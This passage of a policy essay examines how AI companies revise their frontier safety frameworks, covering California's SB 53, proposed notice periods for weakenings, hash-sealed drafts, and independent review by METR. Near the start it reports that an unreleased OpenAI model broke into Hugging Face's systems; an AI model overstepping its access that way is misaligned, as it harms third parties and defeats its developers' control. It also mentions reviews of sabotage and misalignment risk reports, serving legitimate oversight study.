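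The episode also shows that a pre-announced condition may support only part of a company's account of its motives. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach. The sentence from 2025 is good evidence that OpenAI had foreseen a revision at about this point, but no evidence that it had foreseen these measures. OpenAI itself wrote that the breach and the Astra results had together added urgency.

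A company that revises its framework after a breach may be learning from the breach or giving in to pressure from the public scrutiny that followed. If it specified in advance only what would prompt a revision, outsiders can't tell which of these happened. OpenAI could have made its account much easier to believe by publishing a draft of its rules for Critical models in 2025.

### California's 30 days

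The main American law on framework revisions is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update.

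When a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore relax a testing rule on 1 June and tell nobody until 1 July. If it releases a new model during June, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework, which might well reveal the change. If it only trains the model or uses it internally, it does not have to publish anything. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and the public has no right to see them.

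SB 53 does not define a material modification, so a company could plausibly call an edit like the footnote change in version 2.2 of the RSP immaterial. Outsiders would then have no new text to dispute this with. The law also does not specify what a justification must contain, so a phrase such as Anthropic's "to better track the threat model of concern" might be enough.

The same law holds companies to a much stricter standard when employees sue for retaliation. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This is close to the test for a capitulation, with the burden of proof on the company. A company that weakens its framework has to state a reason but does not have to prove that the reason was decisive.

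A company that gives a false reason could still violate SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. An internal memo that contradicted the published justification could be important evidence. But only California's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

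The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that an earlier, tougher draft of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both to address opponents' concerns. Regular audits might have let someone outside a company question which changes it had treated as immaterial.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that expects to break a rule has a reason to amend it first. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. If a government department pressed a company to weaken its framework and the contract required secrecy, the company might argue that it no longer had to publish the change, which would leave outsiders with no record of a change they would especially want to examine.

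### When the law covers a different document

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep companies' commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as models improved or competition grew. In the same announcement, it presented a new Frontier Compliance Framework as its response to SB 53 and said that the RSP would remain voluntary. On 24 February, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the unconditional duty to pause from the RSP. It announced the change openly and gave its reasons the same day, sooner than SB 53 requires. But if SB 53 does not cover the RSP, Anthropic had no legal duty to explain the change.

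OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents have very different rules on revision.

| Rule | What it covers | Latest date for publishing a change | Must the company give reasons? |
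|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.1 and 2.2 | The RSP | Before the change takes effect | No, only record the differences |
| RSP 3.4 | The RSP | The day it takes effect | No, only record the differences |
| Preparedness Framework | Itself | None stated | No |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Itself | 30 days after a material update | Yes |
| SB 53 | The company's "frontier AI framework" | 30 days after a material modification | Yes |

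Under the Preparedness Framework's update clause, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and OpenAI's leadership decides on them. The clause sets no notice period. This matters because the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires sufficient safeguards for Critical models during development, while OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, more loosely allows the company to approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI could probably delete the explicit requirement without changing the legal document.

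The legal document sometimes limits how a company can change its better-known one. In OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the highest tier for cyberattacks is almost word for word the Critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI raised only the Preparedness Framework's threshold, a model could avoid the Critical rules and still be in the top legal tier. OpenAI would then have to treat the model's risks as top-tier under the legal document or amend that document too, which would start the 30-day clock.

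One could also argue that SB 53 covers the voluntary policies directly. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the RSP well. The Attorney General could argue that a company shouldn't be able to exempt its main safety policy from the law by labeling a different document as its framework. The company would answer that SB 53 refers to one framework covering ten listed subjects, and that its compliance document is the one that covers them. Anthropic's statement that the RSP does not use the statutory definition of catastrophic risk supports this answer. The company's reading seems more natural, though Anthropic also concedes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements".

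OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs releases, so a change to that appendix is arguably a change to the legal framework. The ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk wherever it says it, including in an RSP changelog.

A company could close the gap by adding a sentence to its compliance framework saying that any weakening of its voluntary policy counts as a material modification. SB 53 would then require the company to publish a justification for any such change. Because the company must comply with its own framework, the Attorney General could enforce that commitment.

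### Europe, other states and investors

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, keep a changelog of how and why each version changed, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. European regulators can therefore learn of a change before SB 53 requires companies to make it public.

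Europeans outside the AI Office may see much less, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of the framework it keeps for the Code, and a change to the full text might leave the summary unchanged. OpenAI has promised to present material updates of the document to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the Code. But the promise is to present them "for oversight", which does not clearly require the directors' approval.

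The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law codifying SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Outsiders could monitor one national rule more easily than three state ones. But a federal law could override SB 53, which by its own terms gives way to federal law, so anyone who wants a notice period has a reason to seek one in the federal law.

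Securities law adds little for Anthropic, although the company has been listed since November. American listed companies must report certain events within four business days, but a revised AI safety policy is not one of them. A change might have to appear in a quarterly or annual report if it altered the risks to investors, or if Anthropic's other statements would be misleading without it. These rules protect shareholders from financial surprises, so a weakening of the policy that endangered the public without threatening profits might never have to be reported.

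Securities law offers a useful precedent, however. Its four-day rule covers amendments to the code of ethics for a company's senior officers, except technical, administrative and other non-substantive ones. The deadline is much shorter than 30 days, and the rule shows that a law can separate substantive changes to a company's own rules from trivial ones without a long list of definitions.

### A waiting period for weakenings

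A better rule would require companies to publish any weakening of their frameworks, with reasons, 30 days before it takes effect, rather than within 30 days afterward, as California requires. Companies could still strengthen their frameworks immediately.

A waiting period could delay urgent protections if it applied to every change. If OpenAI had needed to wait 30 days from 7 August before imposing its new controls on Astra, they would have started on 6 September, three days after the model's release. A rule that delays only changes that weaken the framework avoids this problem. A framework also sets only a minimum, so a company can add protections without amending it, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls in August.

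A weakening can occasionally be urgent too. A filter against biological weapons might block doctors from information they need during an epidemic, or a test the framework requires might turn out to be dangerous to run. The company could then act first and explain afterwards, as under the immediate-hazard rule in clinical trials. The exception should cover only the part of the rule that causes the harm, and it should lapse after 30 days unless the company has proposed a permanent change in the ordinary way by then. OpenAI's framework already has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly, and a similar condition for this exception would keep a company from treating a rival's product launch as an emergency.

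The objection about lobbying is stronger. A month's notice would give investors, customers and governments time to demand further concessions, and they usually have better access to a company's leaders than safety researchers do. Rivals would also learn that a competitor was about to relax a rule, and might relax theirs first. But well-connected people can already lobby a company without public notice. Staff and chosen reviewers saw the February rewrite in advance, while the public saw it only when it was published. Public notice would mostly give people without that access a chance to comment. If the company also published the comments it received and marked any later edits, outsiders could see what each party had requested and what the company then changed.

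A notice period required only for revisions that weaken a framework, including those that also add duties, would have applied to seven of Anthropic's eight revisions, all except version 3.2. After the February rewrite, Anthropic's revisions came 37, 27, 27 and 43 days apart, so the notice period for one would sometimes have begun before the previous revision took effect. Anthropic could have grouped the less urgent changes into one revision a quarter. It would have lost some flexibility, and a clearer definition of a threshold might have arrived a month or two late. Corrections of typos could be exempt, but a change should not be exempt just because the company calls it a clarification.

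A company could also abuse the rule by announcing weakenings it did not yet want and keeping them ready until it did. The SEC found insiders doing something similar with overlapping trading plans. A notice should expire if the company has not adopted the change within, say, 60 days of the notice, and the company should have to explain why it let the notice lapse. The exact numbers are guesses. I suggest thirty days' notice because California's legislators have already accepted that as a reasonable time to publish and explain a revised framework, and a company that has finished drafting a change needs no more time to explain it before adoption than after.

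## Dated internal records and external review of amendments

Thirty days' notice would establish the date of a finished text, but the company usually makes the decisions behind it earlier, in private. Outsiders have not seen the drafts, memos and board papers that could explain Anthropic's footnote edit of May 2025 or its rewrite of February 2026. A company can make such papers usable as evidence by proving their dates without publishing them, or by letting an independent reviewer read them. Doing both would be best, because a proven date shows little about what a draft was for, and a reviewer who arrives late has to trust the dates on the documents the company provides.

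### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Certain wording existed by a certain date | Whether anyone with authority meant to adopt it |
| Option memo | Which alternatives staff compared, and their reasons | Reasons that staff gave only aloud |
| Written dissent | Which objections the decision-makers had heard | Whether the objections were right |
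| Board paper | What the directors read before voting | What persuaded them |
| Minutes | Who attended, what they decided, an outline of the debate | Most of the debate |
| Vote | When the text became the company's decision, and who opposed it | Why each director voted that way |
| Publication plan | Whether the release date moved | Whether the content changed |

Option memos are probably the most useful records for detecting that a company gave in to pressure, because they show the company's other options. For example, a January memo might recommend keeping a rule on outside testing and list scrapping it as a cheaper, riskier alternative. In June, after a large customer complains about delays, a new memo might recommend scrapping the rule, citing the same evidence. The final text and the vote would look the same if new research had changed the staff's minds, but the two memos together suggest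 that the complaint changed them.

Written dissents are valuable because the people who wrote them had no reason to make the company's later account look good. But a dissent shows only what one colleague believed, and a lack of dissents in the file is weak evidence of agreement, since people often avoid putting objections to their boss in writing.

Someone usually writes up board minutes after the meeting, often with a lawyer's help, and the directors approve them at a later meeting. In the weeks between, the account can drift towards the official explanation. A company could guard against this by timestamping the first draft as well as the approved version.

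Anthropic already keeps a deliberation record of this kind for its Risk Reports. Staff look for weaknesses in each draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must pass the staff's feedback and the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The RSP does not require a similar record when the company amends the policy itself.

### Sealing a draft without publishing it

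A hash commitment lets a company prove later that a document existed on a certain date while keeping its contents secret until then. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Hash Standard (FIPS 180-4) defines a common one, SHA-256, whose fingerprints are always 64 characters long. Even the smallest edit produces a completely different fingerprint. Changing "hello" to "Hello", for example, changes the first eight characters from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

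To seal a draft and open it later:

1. Staff add a long random number to the file that contains the draft.
2. Software calculates the file's fingerprint.
3. The company publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file private.
4. When it announces the revision, perhaps months later, the company publishes the file, random number included.
5. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches the published one, nobody has altered the file since.

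The random number keeps outsiders from confirming a guess about what a document says. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to a document, but without the random number, an outsider could guess the document and check whether its fingerprint matches. If seven directors each voted yes or no, only 2⁷ = 128 records of the vote are possible, and someone who knew the format could try them all in a moment.

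The company might also try to cheat by preparing a strict draft and a lax draft with the same fingerprint and later revealing whichever suited it. With SHA-256, the best general method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 11 billion years at a billion trillion attempts a second. Older functions are less safe. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. A company should therefore use a current function and state which one it is.

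If the fingerprint appears only on the company's own website, outsiders still have to trust the company about the date. A trusted timestamp removes that need. Under the usual technical standard, RFC 3161, the company sends the fingerprint, but not the draft, to an outside timestamping service. The service adds the time and a serial number, then signs the result with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature using the service's public key. Outsiders do have to trust the service's clock and assume that nobody has stolen its secret key, so using two unrelated services is sensible.

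An outside reviewer can also show that a draft existed by a certain date. METR saw an early draft of version 3.0 of the RSP before Anthropic adopted it in February 2026. METR could have published the draft's fingerprint the day it arrived without revealing any of the text. If Anthropic had then released the draft after the rewrite, anyone could have checked which passages predated the Pentagon's ultimatum. METR could presumably still confirm the date from its own files, but outsiders would have to take its word.

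### Many drafts, one revelation

A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain time, but not that any executive had read it or intended to adopt it. A company could also timestamp a dozen sealed drafts and open only the one that matches its later amendment, which would make the match almost worthless as evidence.

A numbered public register would make it harder for a company to hide some of its sealed drafts. Each draft would get the next number, a date and a subject, such as "duty to pause". Each entry would also contain the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone deleted number 15, the fingerprint in number 16 would not match number 14. If the company changed the duty to pause, it would open every draft on that subject or list the numbers it was withholding, with reasons. If the register listed five drafts and the company opened one, outsiders would at least know that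 four were missing.

A company could register only the lax drafts it might later want and leave out the strict ones, so someone with access to its files would have to check that the register was complete. The company could also seal a statement on the first of every month giving the text its executives would adopt if they had to decide that day, even if the statement were only "no change planned". If it sealed "no change planned" three times in the autumn, it could hardly claim in January that it had settled on a new text in the summer.

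Monthly statements would also show how long a company had let people rely on a promise it intended to drop. Companies will dislike disclosing that, but it is a good reason for outsiders to want the statements.

### Privilege, trade secrets and delay

Some records will have to stay private for longer than others. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and the company can lose that protection by showing them to an outsider. Under the RSP, Anthropic may withhold material even from reviewers of its Risk Reports if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to keep it confidential, though Anthropic expects to do so rarely.

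Attorney-client privilege is narrower than companies sometimes suggest. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that it covers what a client told a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A company could therefore withhold its lawyers' advice on California's SB 53, but privilege would not cover the date of the board's vote merely because a lawyer was present. Keeping legal advice in separate files would make the other records easier to release. For each document it withholds, the company could give the date, author and general subject, much as parties to American lawsuits do.

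If a draft contains trade secrets, the company can calculate a separate fingerprint for each paragraph, using a different random number each time, and seal the whole list of fingerprints. If three of the forty paragraphs contain secrets, the company can later publish the other 37 and show only the fingerprints of those three. Readers can then check that the 37 are genuine and see exactly where text was withheld.

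Many secrets also lose their value with time. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting, including the votes by name and the dissenters' reasons. It publishes near-verbatim transcripts about five years later. An AI company could publish the vote, the dissents and the main reasons with each amendment, then release the memos and drafts after a year or two. Five years seems too long for AI, since most of the models involved would be obsolete and many of the directors might have left.

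### Whether records discourage candour

People who expect others to read their words may stop saying what they think. Directors could make their decisions by phone and file only written approvals that reveal little about their reasoning.

The Federal Reserve accidentally provided a good test of how publishing records affects internal debate. Its staff had long kept transcripts of interest-rate meetings without most committee members knowing. After pressure from Congress in 1993, the committee agreed to publish them, and researchers could compare how members spoke before and after the change. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement about interest rates. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse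 the language of the meetings. They found that members conformed more but also prepared better, and their measure of influence suggested that better preparation mattered more.

The objection therefore has merit but isn't decisive, and it applies much more to transcripts than to memos and votes. To audit an amendment, outsiders need to know which options the directors considered and who opposed the choice, but not every doubt that someone expressed. A company could leave junior staff's names out of the published version. If the directors do switch to phone calls to avoid leaving records, a reviewer can report that a major decision left almost no record, which is useful information.

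### What a reviewer of an amendment would ask

A reviewer can read papers that the company can't publish and judge whether they are complete. For an amendment to a safety framework, the main questions would be:

- When did this wording first appear, and what stricter alternatives did the company consider?
- Who had asked for a change by then, and when did the company begin to expect such demands?
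- Which test results had the drafters seen?
- What would the old and new texts each require of the company's present models, and of those in training?
- What did the trust advise, and when did the board vote?
- Do the published reasons match the ones in the memos?

The reviewer would need the kind of access METR has already had for other purposes. In a pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees. For an amendment, the existing documents would matter most, because staff wrote them before anyone asked for an explanation. Interviews are better for filling gaps, such as explaining a one-line entry in the minutes of a meeting.

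The reviewer would also need to keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows why someone should compare public reasons with private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. The two versions don't contradict each other, but a reader of the private one would be much less sure that the speedup was below two.

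METR read the private version and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. On 8 July, one week before the date the report covered, Anthropic had made its threshold for automated AI research harder to cross. An outsider would naturally ask whether those models would have crossed the threshold as it was worded in April.

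METR's later figures allow a rough answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The April wording required a factor of two, so on these figures the models fell short of the speed test under both versions.

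The July revision of the speed test can change the result only if progress without AI would have been slower than its fastest earlier pace. METR estimates that it would have been faster than the pace of 2024 and 2025, which is mild evidence that the amendment did not exempt a model that the April text would have covered. The evidence is mild because METR was very uncertain, its figures are for October rather than July, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. A reviewer of the amendment could make the same comparison with Anthropic's own July figures and find out whether the people who drafted the new wording had seen them.

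### The reviews that the RSP provides for

The RSP provides for outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and of its compliance with procedure, but it does not require outside review of amendments.

An external reviewer of a Risk Report assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether Anthropic's redactions are justified. The review is required only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out something important, or when the trust requests it. Anthropic must give the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may therefore make its decision before it receives the comments, although it hopes to eventually receive them first.

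The trust could have amendments reviewed indirectly, through its power to request reviews of risk reports. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, including the revised thresholds for weapons and AI research. Because the trust may request a review of part of a report, it could ask an outsider to assess that section alone. The reviewer would be judging Anthropic's account of changes already in force, and the RSP would not entitle them to see the drafts or the board papers.

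About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party compliance review to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could reasonably check that the board approved each amendment, that the company consulted the trust, and that it published the text on time. But the RSP limits this review to procedure, so a reviewer who found that the company had followed every step would have no reason to ask why the board relaxed a rule.

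*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood, Sophie Williams and colleagues, considers who could conduct such reviews, what information they could use, and how much reviewers could publish. The paper argues that reviews could make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and reassure outsiders that they do. It also warns of leaks, costs and damage to a company's reputation, but suggests that practices from other industries can partly prevent these problems.

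A compliance review takes the rules as given, so a company that relaxes a rule one day and meets the relaxed version the next will pass. Reviewers could correct much of this by also reporting whether the company would have complied with the text in force at the start of the year. In 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval after finishing a round of tests three days late. For such a year, the reviewer would report that the company had not complied with the earlier text, whatever the merits of the longer interval.

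### Reviews that METR completed in 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show what a reviewer with inside access can find, although they are not reviews of amendments. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small survey of its staff, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

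The same verdict would be useful for an amendment. A reviewer might conclude that a new threshold is sensible but that the company's published reasons do not support it. Outsiders could then infer that the company probably had other reasons, which would still be worth looking for, though the verdict would not show that the company had given in to anyone.

METR also keeps a record of how its own reviews change. When Anthropic planned corrections to the section on automated research, METR published its review of the original alongside an updated one and recommended that readers start with the original. Earlier, in March, METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of a report on sabotage and included an appendix on how its two reviews differed. A reviewer of a draft amendment could publish one opinion on the draft and another on the final text, so that outsiders could see what the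 company changed after hearing criticism.

For the March review, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft critique by an internal team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic has therefore already shown outsiders a deliberation record that criticizes its own work, and it could also show them an option memo.

### Before and after version 3.0

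Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft of the February 2026 rewrite, and Williams and Freund of GovAI read the published text.

| | METR | GovAI's authors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An early draft | The public text |
| Timing | Before adoption, on an unknown date | Within three weeks after adoption |
| Independence | Takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access | Needed no access that Anthropic could withdraw |
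| Main findings | Anthropic is moving into "triage mode"; danger may grow without setting off an alarm | Weaker future commitments, partly offset by more transparency |
| Able to compare the draft with the final text | Yes | No |

Painter's access was better, but it produced less public evidence about the amendment. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes him as saying Anthropic believed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind its models' abilities. He also worried that replacing fixed thresholds with public scorecards could let danger rise gradually without any single moment of alarm. These judgements about the policy's merits don't show when Anthropic settled the text or what it changed after METR commented.

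Early access can also slightly compromise a reviewer's independence. Someone who has suggested improvements to a draft may be reluctant to criticize the final version, and the company can cite the consultation as if it were an endorsement. Publishing the comments, or at least their date and main points, would protect both sides from suspicion.

GovAI's assessment shows that a careful reader can find a lot without inside access. Williams and Freund traced the exception for unsafe rivals back to the first RSP, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version to cover ordinary carelessness by rivals, but the long changelog entry for that version does not mention the change. So Anthropic had begun making its promises depend on its rivals by October 2024, sixteen months before the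 rewrite.

They also pointed out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower and now starts from weaker ones that it may have to raise, a change of direction that a list of edits could easily hide. They were less troubled than others by the end of the duty to pause, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would act on it.

With only the text to work from, however, they often had to guess at the reasons for changes. They noticed that Anthropic had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explanation, and suggested that the company might no longer think these likely to cause a catastrophe. They may well be right, but an internal memo would be better evidence than a close reading of the framework. They updated their article on 17 March to add information about Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards. Another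 reader of the public text could have caught an omission like that, but nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's reading of the draft.

An amendment needs review by both public analysts and people with access to the company's internal records. Public analysts can establish what changed and debate whether it was wise, but only people with that access can determine when the company decided and what it knew at the time.

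### Whether reviewers can be independent

Companies choose their reviewers and control what those reviewers see. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

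Several facts suggest that METR can review Anthropic independently. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it free use of their models. The RSP bars people from reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company, or if they live with, are related to or are romantically involved with a member of its staff. METR also publicly judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate in its May review. But the RSP's restrictions do not cover ordinary friendships, and a reviewer who hopes for further access always has some reason to be lenient.

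Authority matters less for amendments than Gyges suggests, because a reviewer can establish how a change came about without being able to block it. The reviewer does need the right to publish, and the terms of METR's recent work vary considerably on this.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, though, because outsiders never learn about the reviews that a company suppresses. If a company commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the three unfavourable ones, the public would see only the seven favourable ones. Announcing each review when it starts would largely solve this, because outsiders would notice if a report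 never appeared.

METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected the findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

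Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This should be less of a problem for reviews of amendments, because a company would struggle to justify redacting the date of a vote or the number of alternatives the board considered, neither of which would help a competitor train a better model.

On 15 October, three weeks before METR published that assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the September essay that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei said the role of such embedded evaluators was to check adherence to commitments, report incidents and help assess models and training. He did not list reviewing amendments, but evaluators inside the company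 would be well placed to do it. Staff saw drafts of the February rewrite at least three months before its release, and a METR team with the same access could have recorded the dates.

Anthropic can still withdraw this access, which is the strongest part of Gyges's criticism. Amodei has proposed that legislation require auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could give evaluators the right to see the internal documents behind a decision to weaken the framework, without relying on the company's goodwill.

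### Whether enough qualified reviewers exist

Few organizations can do this work. In the RSP, Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment because no well-established bodies or procedures exist for them. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such bodies by promising to work with them, which would show potential founders and funders that there was demand. The October announcement partly addresses their point, since Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR and said it was talking to several others. METR has also worked with several developers at once, in the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

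Reviewing an amendment should take much less effort than assessing a model. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time, and included around fifteen interviews. If reviewing an amendment took one person three weeks, which is only a guess, reviewing the four amendments that weakened Anthropic's framework in 2026 would have taken twelve weeks, less than half as long. Lawyers, historians and accountants could do much of the work, because reconstructing a decision from documents does not require expertise in machine learning. A team would still need at least one machine learning specialist to judge whether a new threshold is any good.

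Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature while companies make few structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so an auditor has no firm standard to audit against.

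This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe, and equally to certifying that an amendment leaves the company's models safe. It has much less force against a review of how the amendment came about, because reviewers can check a structured claim such as "The board approved this text on 12 May, having seen three alternatives" against documents. Reviewers should therefore keep their findings on the amendment's history separate from those on its merits, and be much more confident about the history. They would also need to do more than the auditors whose preferability letters relied on management's own judgement.

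### Staff as a check on false records

A seal can't show that a memo was untrue when someone wrote it, and a reviewer may not notice, but other employees might. A company that invented a reason for dropping a safeguard would need everyone who had worked on the decision to stay silent, including those who later left on bad terms.

Under Anthropic's RSP, staff can report possible violations anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's team. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the person who made the report, and update the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask Anthropic informally whether something might be a violation, which should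 help people who are unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

Former employees matter too, because they no longer fear for their jobs. Anthropic has promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff may still have to keep some information confidential, so someone who knew a memo was false might be free to say so but not to release the memo. A sealed register would help, because a former employee could cite the number of the entry that the company should open.

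The reporting channel is weak where amendments are concerned. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP together, but only complaints about the officer are guaranteed to reach a director. An employee who thought the chief executive had misled the board might have to report it to an executive who works for the chief executive.

The reporting channel is also meant for breaches of the RSP, and giving a false reason for an amendment may not count as a breach. The policy requires Anthropic to record the differences between versions, but not to explain them truthfully. SB 53 partly closes this gap by banning misleading statements. It also requires large developers to let staff who work on serious safety incidents report violations anonymously. Anthropic could close most of the rest of the gap by adding a sentence to the RSP promising that its published reasons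 for each amendment are accurate and that it has kept the records behind them. Employees could then report false reasons or missing records as violations, and the annual compliance reviewer could check for them.
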